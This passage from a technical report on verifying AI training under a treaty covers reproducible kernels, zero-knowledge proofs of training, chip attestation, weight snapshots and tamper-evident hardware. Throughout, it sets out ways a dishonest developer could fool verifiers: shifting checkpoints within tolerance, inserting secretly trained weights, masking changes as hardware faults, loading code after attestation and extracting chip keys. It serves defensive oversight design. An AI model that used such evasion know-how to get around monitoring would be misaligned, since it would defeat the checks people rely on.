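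The segment check limits this growth by keeping each repeat short, but a prover can exploit the tolerance ε. Suppose ε is 2% of the distance that the weights move in a segment, and the run has 30,000 segments. At the end of each segment, the prover shifts the weights by a little under 2% of that distance, always in the same direction, and records the shifted weights as the checkpoint. The verifier starts the next segment from that checkpoint, so the earlier shift doesn't count towards the next error, and every segment passes. The shifts could add up to nearly 600 segments' worth of movement, provided later training doesn't undo them. A smaller ε would force the prover to make smaller shifts, but if ε were below the noise level of honest repeats, the check would reject honest provers.

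Cankaya also worries that a prover could use the slack to hide extra work on monitored chips, or to smuggle out information through small variations in a model's output. Statistical checks can limit how much gets through but can't stop it entirely.

Requiring an exact match removes the allowance for differences between the two results. It also saves storage and communication, because the two sides can compare 32-byte hashes of their checkpoints instead of terabytes of weights. Some cryptographic proofs of training also need exact repeatability.

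### Deterministic kernels and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use kernels that always add in the same order. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces unpredictable operations and stops with an error where it has no replacement. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), this mode guarantees repeatable results only within the same PyTorch release and on the same platform.

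For most operations, a fixed order takes little extra time. Qiang and colleagues explain that a large training batch contains enough separate sums to keep all the GPU's processors busy, so a kernel rarely needs to split a single sum between them. The slowdown comes mainly from the backward pass of attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in the text. Many processors add to the same gradient during this pass, and a fixed order makes some wait for others. In FlashAttention-3, a common attention program, the waiting reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that the processors reach each shared gradient at different times, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

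In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much deterministic kernels slow down whole training steps. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s, choosing a deterministic kernel for each operation. Steps took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Attention accounted for most of the slowdown. On a $100 million training run, these slowdowns would add between $1.6 million and $8.2 million. The overhead rises with text length, so it could exceed 8.2% for developers who train on longer documents.

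Those eight chips divided the work in a way that is easy to make deterministic. Each stored a share of the weights, fetched the rest when needed, and processed its own part of the batch. Large runs usually also use tensor parallelism, which splits the computation inside a layer. Suppose one output of a layer is the sum of 16,384 products, split across eight chips. Each chip holds an eighth of the weights and adds up 2,048 products. In every layer, the chips then have to combine their partial sums before the next layer can use the result.

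Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call tensor parallelism the hard case. The fast method that NVIDIA's communication software uses within a server did not always give the same result for messages above 128 megabytes. They found two settings that gave consistent results, but one reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and the other by 89%, which they consider unusable.

A loss of bandwidth need not slow training by the same proportion, because chips can compute while they exchange data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per step, or much less if the exchanges overlap with computation. They have not tested this on a full training run. They propose a custom program that fixes the order of addition for eight chips in one server. This seems feasible because the connections between the chips and the sizes of the messages stay the same during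 training.

The best evidence that determinism is practical at large scale comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wrote deterministic kernels for pre-training, later training and everyday use. In the backward pass of attention, each processor writes to its own area of memory, and a separate step then adds the stored values in a fixed order. DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal, though no outsider seems to have confirmed this. DeepSeek wanted training to be repeatable so that it could find bugs and explain sudden jumps in the loss, so other developers might already want the determinism a regulator would require.

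Even with deterministic kernels, an honest run won't match everywhere, because chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error (silent data corruption). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 events in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If that run has 30,000 segments, these errors alone could make about 0.3% to 3% of them fail an exact check. A verifier therefore can't treat one mismatch as proof of cheating, and a prover could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults. Nobody has yet shown that a statistical test can reliably distinguish the two.

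### Recording rounding decisions

Deterministic kernels don't help a verifier that uses a different type of chip from the prover. Srivastava and colleagues designed a method for this case. The prover computes each layer with 64 bits per number and then rounds the results to 32 bits. Differences between chips begin in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because two chips can then round it in different directions, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier follows the log wherever its own chip would round the other way.

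With this log, all three types of GPU produced identical weights, both when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

The method looks much less suitable for a frontier run. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 10 trillion tokens would produce 400 petabytes of logs, and a larger model would produce more per token. Frontier chips also get much of their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which the trainer would have to replace with higher-precision arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

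The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose among 2^n versions of the model, if the trainer knows which chip the auditor will use and finds n values close enough to a midpoint. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, because every version must still be trained with the declared data and settings, but they call for more research.

### Recording the set-up

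Cankaya left the kernels as they were and looked for the information that a verifier would need to reproduce their results. The tests covered inference, the use of a finished model, with ordinary software on NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the following stayed the same:

- the model of chip, though not the individual chip;
- the weights, in the number format actually used;
- the way in which the chips divided the model between them;
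- the versions of all the software and kernels;
- the number of requests that the chips processed together at each step.

The only exceptions were some kernels for compressed weights, which used atomic addition. Software versions mattered a great deal. Upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors (CPUs) that imitates every rounding decision of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block of a 4-billion-weight model. This matters for a treaty because the verifier might not need the prover's chips or have to trust chips the prover supplied. The rounding errors can also serve as evidence, since adding an undeclared request to a batch often changes the last digits of the other results.

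These results do not show that training is repeatable enough to check. Cankaya did not test the backward pass or how chips sum gradients with one another, and both can involve atomic addition. The prover would have to use deterministic versions of those operations, and the record would have to be longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add to it the exact order in which chips sum their results, the communication settings and all the random seeds.

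Emulating the chips would also take far longer for training than for inference. A verifier can check one inference request in isolation, but a weight update depends on the gradients from a whole batch. By Cankaya's estimates for a model with 100 billion active weights, one server CPU could emulate a 6,000-token request in about 12 minutes. Emulating a single training step on 10 million tokens would take the same CPU about six weeks, so a verifier of training would still want its own GPUs.

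If the verifier has fewer GPUs than the prover, it must still add numbers in the prover's order. It could compute the share of each of the prover's chips in turn, save the partial sums, and then combine them in the recorded order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a simpler solution for tensor parallelism, with kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order however many chips share a layer.

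### Reinforcement learning

In RL, developers often use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. The two programs use different kernels, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch affects training as well as any later check, and developers have their own reasons to remove it. The tree-based kernels made vLLM, a program for generating text, match the training software bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes similar work by the developers of SGLang, another text-generation program, who extended it to fully reproducible RL training.

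Generation is difficult to repeat because requests finish at different times, so the batch size keeps changing and the software switches kernels. Batch-invariant kernels solve this by giving each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. In SGLang, they added about 34% overhead. RL takes up at most a tenth of the computation in the running example, so the kernels would add at most about 3.4% to the total.

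The slowdown can be larger in other systems. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper proposes generating text with the fast kernels, then checking and redoing tokens only for the requests that need repeatability. This would help little with verification, because the prover can't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose to check and so has to make all of them repeatable.

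Cankaya suggests logging the batch size at every step, which may be a better option. The prover can keep its fast kernels, and the log needs only one extra number per step when the system handles prompts and answers separately. The verifier can then regenerate an answer in a batch of the same size and fill the other places with any text of the right length, because the content of the other requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests. This would make it more practical to check whether a prover had discarded answers before grading.

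## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running part of a training run requires a cluster that both sides trust, because the prover has to bring its weights, data and code there. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could keep those files on its own systems and send the verifier a short proof that the committed architecture, weights and data produced the recorded result. The verifier could check the proof without seeing any of them.

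*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) lists four properties that a zero-knowledge proof of training needs. An honest prover can always produce a proof that passes (completeness), and a prover whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of passing (soundness). The verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge), and checking the proof takes much less work than the original computation (succinctness). If a proof covered every operation in a run, the prover would have no unchecked segment in which to hide a change.

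### Proving one matrix multiplication

Training a transformer is mostly matrix multiplication, so a proof of training is largely a chain of proofs that one matrix is the product of two others. Suppose the prover has committed to three secret matrices, A, B and C, and claims that A × B = C. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each entry of C is the dot product of a row of A and a column of B, so the bottom-right entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

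Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove such claims with the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a check of every entry with a check at a few random points:

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. The first sets a mix of rows, with weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. The second sets a mix of columns, with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The rows of A then mix to (5, 6), the columns of B mix to (8, 10), and C mixed both ways gives 100. The claim becomes 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, which is true. If the prover had put 51 in C instead of 50, the mix would have given 106.
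2. The prover writes the two terms of the sum as values of one polynomial, (5 + w)(8 + 2w) = 40 + 18w + 2w², which equals 40 at w = 0 and 60 at w = 1. It sends the polynomial, and the verifier checks that these two values add up to 100.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say w = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. The prover opens its commitments at the chosen points, which gives 9 for A, 16 for B and 100 for C, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144. A false polynomial would almost certainly fail, because two different quadratics agree at two points at most.

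The prover needs a commitment that lets it reveal a matrix's value at a random point while keeping the entries hidden. Real systems also mask the numbers the prover sends, which would otherwise leak information about the matrices. They draw the random numbers from about 2^254 possibilities, so a cheating prover is very unlikely to succeed by luck. The verifier's work grows slowly because a sum of 2^n terms takes only n rounds, so a sum of 16,384 products takes 14 rounds.

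Some operations in a transformer, such as the exponentials in attention, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of valid pairs.

Sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this substitution for checking a model's answers but not for training, where the verifier wants to know that a particular sequence of operations took place. The differences would also build up over a run, so the converted model would drift from the recorded checkpoints.

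### How far existing systems have got

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented *zkDL*, which they believed to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training to work for networks with millions of weights. Their system combines proofs from different layers and steps without following the order in which training computed them. Kaizen (2024) proves complete training iterations of an image classifier, including the backward pass.

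Liao and colleagues handled much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. They later renamed their system VeriLoRA. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers similar fine-tuning and adds rules about data. Its proof fails if the trainer uses a disallowed example, changes a setting, or skips or reorders an update.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
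| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One full training iteration | 882 s |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One training iteration | 328 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one text | 249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size not reported | One LoRA step | 17–31 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 131 s |

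The 249 seconds exclude the 554 seconds spent computing the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* repeated the test on another 13-billion-weight model with a 2,048-token text, which took 327 seconds. The paper puts the slowdown at about 1,000 times the plain training step. At that speed, proofs for 10 trillion tokens would take one GPU about 50,000 years and would cover only the small set of extra weights.

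Proving a full training run would take even more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate by Baker and colleagues (2025) that the overhead would be about 500,000 times the training itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving the finished model's loss instead of its training. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model reaches on it. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the training run. So far they have timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the times. This proof doesn't show which training method was used, but it might expose the looped block in the running example. Weights trained with a block that runs four times would probably perform badly in the declared architecture,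 where it runs once, unless the developer had also trained them for that case.

Most of these systems also expose the training process. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a proof of training hides the data and the weights, but the public program that checks the proof contains a description of the training process. This helps a verifier who wants to compare the design with a whitelist, but the design is often the trade secret that the developer most wants to protect.

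### Merkle trees

The most ambitious attempt to reduce computation and preserve secrecy uses Merkle trees. With an ordinary hash commitment, a verifier must hash the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the prover reveal one item and show that it belongs to the committed file.

The prover hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. To reveal the third of eight items, the prover sends that item and three hashes: one for item 4, one for items 1 and 2 together, and one for items 5 to 8. The verifier combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to what the prover sends, so revealing one number from a table of a billion takes 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

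### A design for frontier pre-training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a system for the pre-training of dense models that would keep the architecture secret and add only a few percent to the developer's costs. They have not built it yet. It would work in six steps:

1. **Specification.** The developer writes a machine-readable file that describes one complete training step. The file lists every operation in every layer, forward and backward, along with the optimiser, the number formats, the order of additions, the division of work between chips, and the seeds that determine each batch. The file stays private.
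2. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes H(H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The verifier then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them. This connects the commitment to a program that really runs.
3. **Published roots.** During every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in each layer, such as the layer's input and output. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers, would produce 756 roots per step. The developer links them into a chain of hashes, so that it can't replace one later. Network taps fingerprint the traffic between servers as independent evidence.
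4. **Random challenge.** The verifier commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries the developer must prove. The developer can't predict the choice, and the verifier can't change it.
5. **Local re-run.** The developer loads the stored weights and repeats the chosen step on its own GPUs to recover the full tables behind the roots. The repeat has to match bit for bit, which is why the design requires deterministic kernels.
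6. **Sampled proof.** A public checking program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that a program ran correctly on secret inputs. For each chosen entry of a matrix product, the program checks the row, the column and the result against the published roots. It then repeats the multiplications and additions with the GPU's own rounding. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

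The developer proves a sample of 4,605 entries from each matrix product instead of using sumcheck. The random mixes in sumcheck change the order of addition, which could make a correct result fail the check when numbers are rounded. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. A typical product in Llama 3.1 405B has about 34 million entries, so proving only the sample reduces the work by a factor of about 7,000.

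The sample would have to be ten times as large to give the same assurance when only 0.1% of the entries are wrong. Checking a rule about architecture seldom requires that sensitivity, because a different architecture usually changes nearly every value in the layers it affects.

### What the private specification proves

The sampled proof shows that the checked parts of the run matched the committed file, but not that the file describes a permitted design. The verifier sees only the file's hash, and the same checking program works for any model. The prover in the running example could therefore write the looped block into its secret file and still pass every challenge.

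The verifier does learn the number of layers, because it can count the published roots. A prover that had publicly declared 60 layers would contradict itself by publishing roots for 120. If it published roots for only 60 while the block ran four times, its records would be inconsistent, because the values entering the block on its last pass would differ from those that left the layer before the block. This mismatch would occur in every step, so a single challenge at that point in any step would reveal it.

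For the rest of the design, the verifier needs to check the file itself. The simplest way is for an inspector to read it in a secure room and confirm that its hash matches the commitment. The inspector would learn the architecture but would not need the weights or the data.

A second zero-knowledge proof could keep even the architecture secret. Both sides would agree on a public program that checks a specification against the whitelist, and the prover would show that its secret specification passes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan similar proofs for other claims, such as a limit on total FLOP or the absence of RL. Their file format should make such a program fairly easy to write, because it allows only certain types of operation. But the published format gives the dimensions of each matrix multiplication, not which weights it uses. A rule against loops would probably require the format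 to identify the weights, since otherwise reusing 60 layers could look the same as adding 60 new ones.

### Weak points in the sampling

No outside group seems to have published a detailed criticism of the design. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's report on a meeting of over 100 researchers in May, mentions work on proving how much computation training used but doesn't assess that work. The most useful criticism so far is in the designers' appendix.

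They write that the method is good at detecting widespread cheating but not a single false step. If 1% of the steps are false, an audit of 1,000 random steps will miss all of them about 0.004% of the time. But if one step in 100,000 is false, the same audit will find it 1% of the time. A prover could therefore train a forbidden model in secret and insert its weights at one point in the record. The same attack works against random re-running, but this design has no equivalent of Choi and colleagues' memorisation check to catch it.

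Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe an audit that costs about $326,000 for a 100,000-step run, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Most of its challenges cover a single operation, and only ten cover a whole step. Proving a whole step costs about $14,000, so proving 1,000 of them would cost $14 million. The audit's overhead is lower than Baker and colleagues' estimate largely because it proves much less of the run.

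The prover also has to keep the old weights. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-weight model takes 81 terabytes, or roughly 400 terabytes if the prover also stores Adam's running averages at four bytes per number. The verifier can wait until the run has ended to choose any step only if the prover stores every step or can recreate it exactly from a checkpoint. Otherwise, the verifier has to issue its challenges before the prover deletes the files.

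### Measured and estimated costs

Only one of the main overhead figures comes from measuring complete training steps, and that test used a much smaller model than the design is meant for.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic kernels | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
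| Total for the developer | About 2–10% | Estimated for a 405-billion-weight model |
| Proof of one whole step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

With the simpler hashing program, the top of the range would be about 11.5%. These totals exclude the extra time for tensor parallelism. The designers say their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and that proving each multiplication and addition could take up to two-thirds more work than they assumed.

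The 36-month timeline depends on progress with several of the 13 open problems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Kaizen and zkLoRA proved backward passes in converted arithmetic, but nobody has done so with the GPU's own rounding for a transformer of even a million weights. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

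### Training that the design does not yet cover

The design doesn't yet apply to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. This routing is computed while the model runs, so the developer would also have to commit to it and prove that it was computed correctly. The design also doesn't yet cover runs spread across several data centres, because different parties may control the network links that need taps.

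The design also doesn't cover RL, so it can't yet catch the forbidden grader in the running example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline an extension in which the developer commits to the random seeds for generating answers and includes the scoring rule in the specification. If the grader is a trained model, it would need its own proof of training. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers. To catch a grader that reads the chain of thought, the specification would also have to describe how the training program assembles the grader's input, which their outline omits.

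## Attested chips and on-chip logs

Attestation takes very little computation, because a chip only has to sign a statement about the firmware and software it is running. However, the verifier has to trust the chip and the company that made it. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, but proving a whole run would take far more computation than the training itself.

### From a burned-in key to a signed report

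Attestation relies on digital signatures. A chip signs a message with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together the process for the H100 from patents, presentations, experiments and the one part of the system whose code is public. Combined with attestation by the server's main processor (CPU), it works like this:

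1. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into fuses on the GPU. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also records a hash of the firmware, called a measurement. The signature shows that NVIDIA wrote the firmware, and the measurement shows which version it is, since an old version may have a known flaw.
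3. The CPU, which runs the training program and sends work to the GPU, measures the software that it loads.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU adds its identity, firmware measurements and security settings, and signs the result with a key derived from its burned-in identity. The random number stops the prover from replaying an old report. The CPU signs a similar report about the software.
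5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the values that genuine components should give. For NVIDIA's own components, the company supplies a signed list of these "golden" measurements, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains.

Intel attests a CPU and a GPU together through two independent verification services, its own and NVIDIA's.

Attestation usually comes as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a machine that prevents anything outside it from reading or changing the code and data inside. Chipmakers sell TEEs mainly to cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. The CPU encrypts the customer's memory and any data it sends to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data and works on them in ordinary memory, behind a firewall.

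For a verifier, the possible attacker is now the user of the chip, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In a cloud, the customer and the owner of the machine watch each other, but a frontier developer may be both.

### The program and the rule

Attestation identifies the program that a machine loaded, but it can't establish whether that program implements a permitted design.

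NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes results that include the driver version, the firmware version, whether the measurements match the expected ones, and whether the random number matches. None of these results describes the training code. The prover in the running example could train its looped block on a genuine GPU with up-to-date firmware and pass all of these checks. The CPU's report would contain a hash of the training program, but the hash is useless to a verifier who doesn't know what code produced it.

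Someone therefore has to review the code and compile it to confirm that it produces the attested hash. The verifier can then add that hash to a list of approved programs. But engineers often change code during a run, and every change produces a new hash. A regulator could reduce the work by requiring new approval only for changes to the files that define the architecture and the grading, as long as the other files can't override them.

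A measurement taken when the program starts also misses whatever the program loads later. If the template for the grader's input is in a separate text file, the prover could obtain a clean report and then load a template that includes the chain of thought. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a remedy from the company EQTY Lab. The keys in the CPU and GPU sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which signs all code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor who receives the complete files can check them against the signatures.

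Petrie and Aarne suggest that software could eventually replace the auditor, so the developer wouldn't have to show anyone its design. For instance, developers could write training code through a programming interface that blocks forbidden workloads. But a developer can always run other software without these checks, so attestation gives evidence only about the runs the developer chooses to attest.

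### Training across many machines

In a frontier run, thousands of GPUs constantly exchange partial sums and gradients. The hardware has to protect these exchanges too, or someone could alter the data between two attested chips. When Gu and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, NVIDIA had disabled multi-GPU confidential computing on the H100's generation of chips.

The newest hardware is much better suited to the task. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced at CES 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed as without encryption, but no outsider seems to have tested this on a large training run. Cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing include Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, according to Tech Edition's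 *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, with network cards and switches passing data between them. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for several of those devices. But Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list unsolved problems in the outline of a June talk: manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, the standards for attestation policies have gaps, and separately attested parts are hard to bind into one system. Without that binding, a genuine chip elsewhere could respond to the verifier in place of the chip doing the work.

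*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the month before that talk, describes existing confidential computing as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training. Vera Rubin may change this, but no developer appears to have published a frontier run attested from end to end.

### Weight snapshots

Shavit proposed a scheme in which the chip has to attest only to its logging firmware, so the verifier needn't approve each training program in advance. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies whatever model weights are in the chip's memory to the prover's storage. It then hashes the copy. The chip can keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.

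The snapshots have to happen at random times because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. They reveal very little, since the prover keeps the weights and the verifier sees only a hash.

Later, the verifier picks a chip and reads its hashes. For each hash, the prover must produce the matching weights and a training transcript showing how they were produced. The verifier checks the transcript by re-running parts of the training.

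Snapshots also help with the undeclared run in the running example. If the prover trained the secret model on monitored chips, those chips hold fingerprints of its weights, so the prover must either admit to the run or forge a transcript for it.

Three practical problems remain. First, a prover could run old firmware that doesn't log anything, then update it shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, the chips must block downgrades to older firmware and attest to the update well before the inspection.

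The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the compiled code as well, so that the verifier can work out later where the weights were. That code could also help expose a forbidden architecture, since it would probably show a block of layers running four times.

The hardest problem is that people also use AI chips for work other than training, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell the two apart, so he would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee then covers only the chips the prover agrees to have monitored, and a prover with something to hide will want as many exemptions as possible.

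### How many chips to inspect

The verifier has to inspect enough chips to find at least one that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula for that number is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m / T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
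| H | FLOP in the incriminating part of the run | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
| C | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |

At full speed, one H100 would need about 115,000 days for this run, so finishing it in 30 days takes about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the prover's stock. Each of these chips logs an average of three snapshots in that time and has an e^−3, or 5%, chance of logging none. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.8% × 95% = 3.6% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. As with transcript segments, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 62 is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^62, or about 90%. The verifier therefore has to inspect about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year, for that chance of detection.

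Shavit's own table gives 771 inspections a year for this case because Shavit assumes that the prover spreads the run over a whole year. The prover then needs only 314 chips, but the verifier has twelve months to find one of them and 63 inspections a month are enough, so the prover gains almost nothing by slowing down.

Shavit defines H as the training run size, in FLOP, above which a rule applies. Snapshots from the first H FLOP aren't incriminating, because the prover could have stopped training at H, so his formula covers runs that reach at least 2H. Excluding those early snapshots would hardly matter for a whitelist that applied from 10^22 FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because nearly every snapshot from a run of 10^25 FLOP would come after the first 10^22.

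Larger runs are easier to detect. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the table gives 60 inspections a year instead of 771. Faster chips make detection harder because the prover needs fewer of them. With chips three times as fast as an H100, the verifier in the worked example would have to inspect about 190 chips a month.

Taking fewer snapshots also raises the number of inspections, to about 230 a month if f falls to 0.01. But frequent snapshots slow down very large runs. If all 100,000 chips worked on one model with f = 0.1, one of them would take a snapshot about every nine seconds. Chips in a run have to wait for one another, so the run would lose more than a tenth of its time if each snapshot froze it for a second. Shavit recommends the lowest frequency that still catches large runs reliably.

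During an inspection, the inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. Inspections can take place at the data centre or, if the prover doesn't want inspectors there, at a neutral site. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number required grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and the calculation assumes the verifier knows who owns each chip.

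### Physical tampering

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of research on verifying AI treaties, chipmakers haven't designed current security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. With that key, a prover could sign a report about firmware that never ran, and a remote verifier would see a valid signature. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, excludes attacks that open the chip's package as highly impractical. That exclusion seems reasonable for protecting a cloud customer, but not for checking a state that owns the chips.

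O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof hardware would defeat all relevant attackers. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly notice that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. Combined with random inspection, tamper evidence should deter a prover that wants to appear compliant. Suppose the prover in the worked example disables logging on all 3,820 chips. If inspectors always recognise a tampered chip, 62 inspections have about a 91% chance of exposing the prover. The chance falls to 70% if they recognise only half of the tampered chips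 they examine, and to 21% if they recognise one in ten. Repeating the inspections for six months would raise the 21% to about 76%, provided the tampered chips stay in the prover's stock. More inspections can therefore partly compensate for poor seals.

Inspectors could adapt the seals and cameras they already use for nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think that doing so unnoticed across much of a data centre would be difficult. Stronger enclosures exist for small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

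Adapting such an enclosure to an AI chip will be hard because the chip draws hundreds of watts, the heat has to escape, and technicians need to reach chips that fail. False alarms could also be a serious nuisance in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one every ten years, 100,000 enclosures would give about 27 a day.

Tamper evidence doesn't restrain a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Only an enclosure that disables the chip could stop that state from using it. Even against covert cheating by a state, *AViD Workshop 2026* warns against relying mainly on attestations from inside a data centre that the state controls, and recommends physical measurements from outside as well.

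### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that observes the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. This processor would check claims about the chip's work and sign the results, so the verifier wouldn't have to see the data. It could also block forbidden work.

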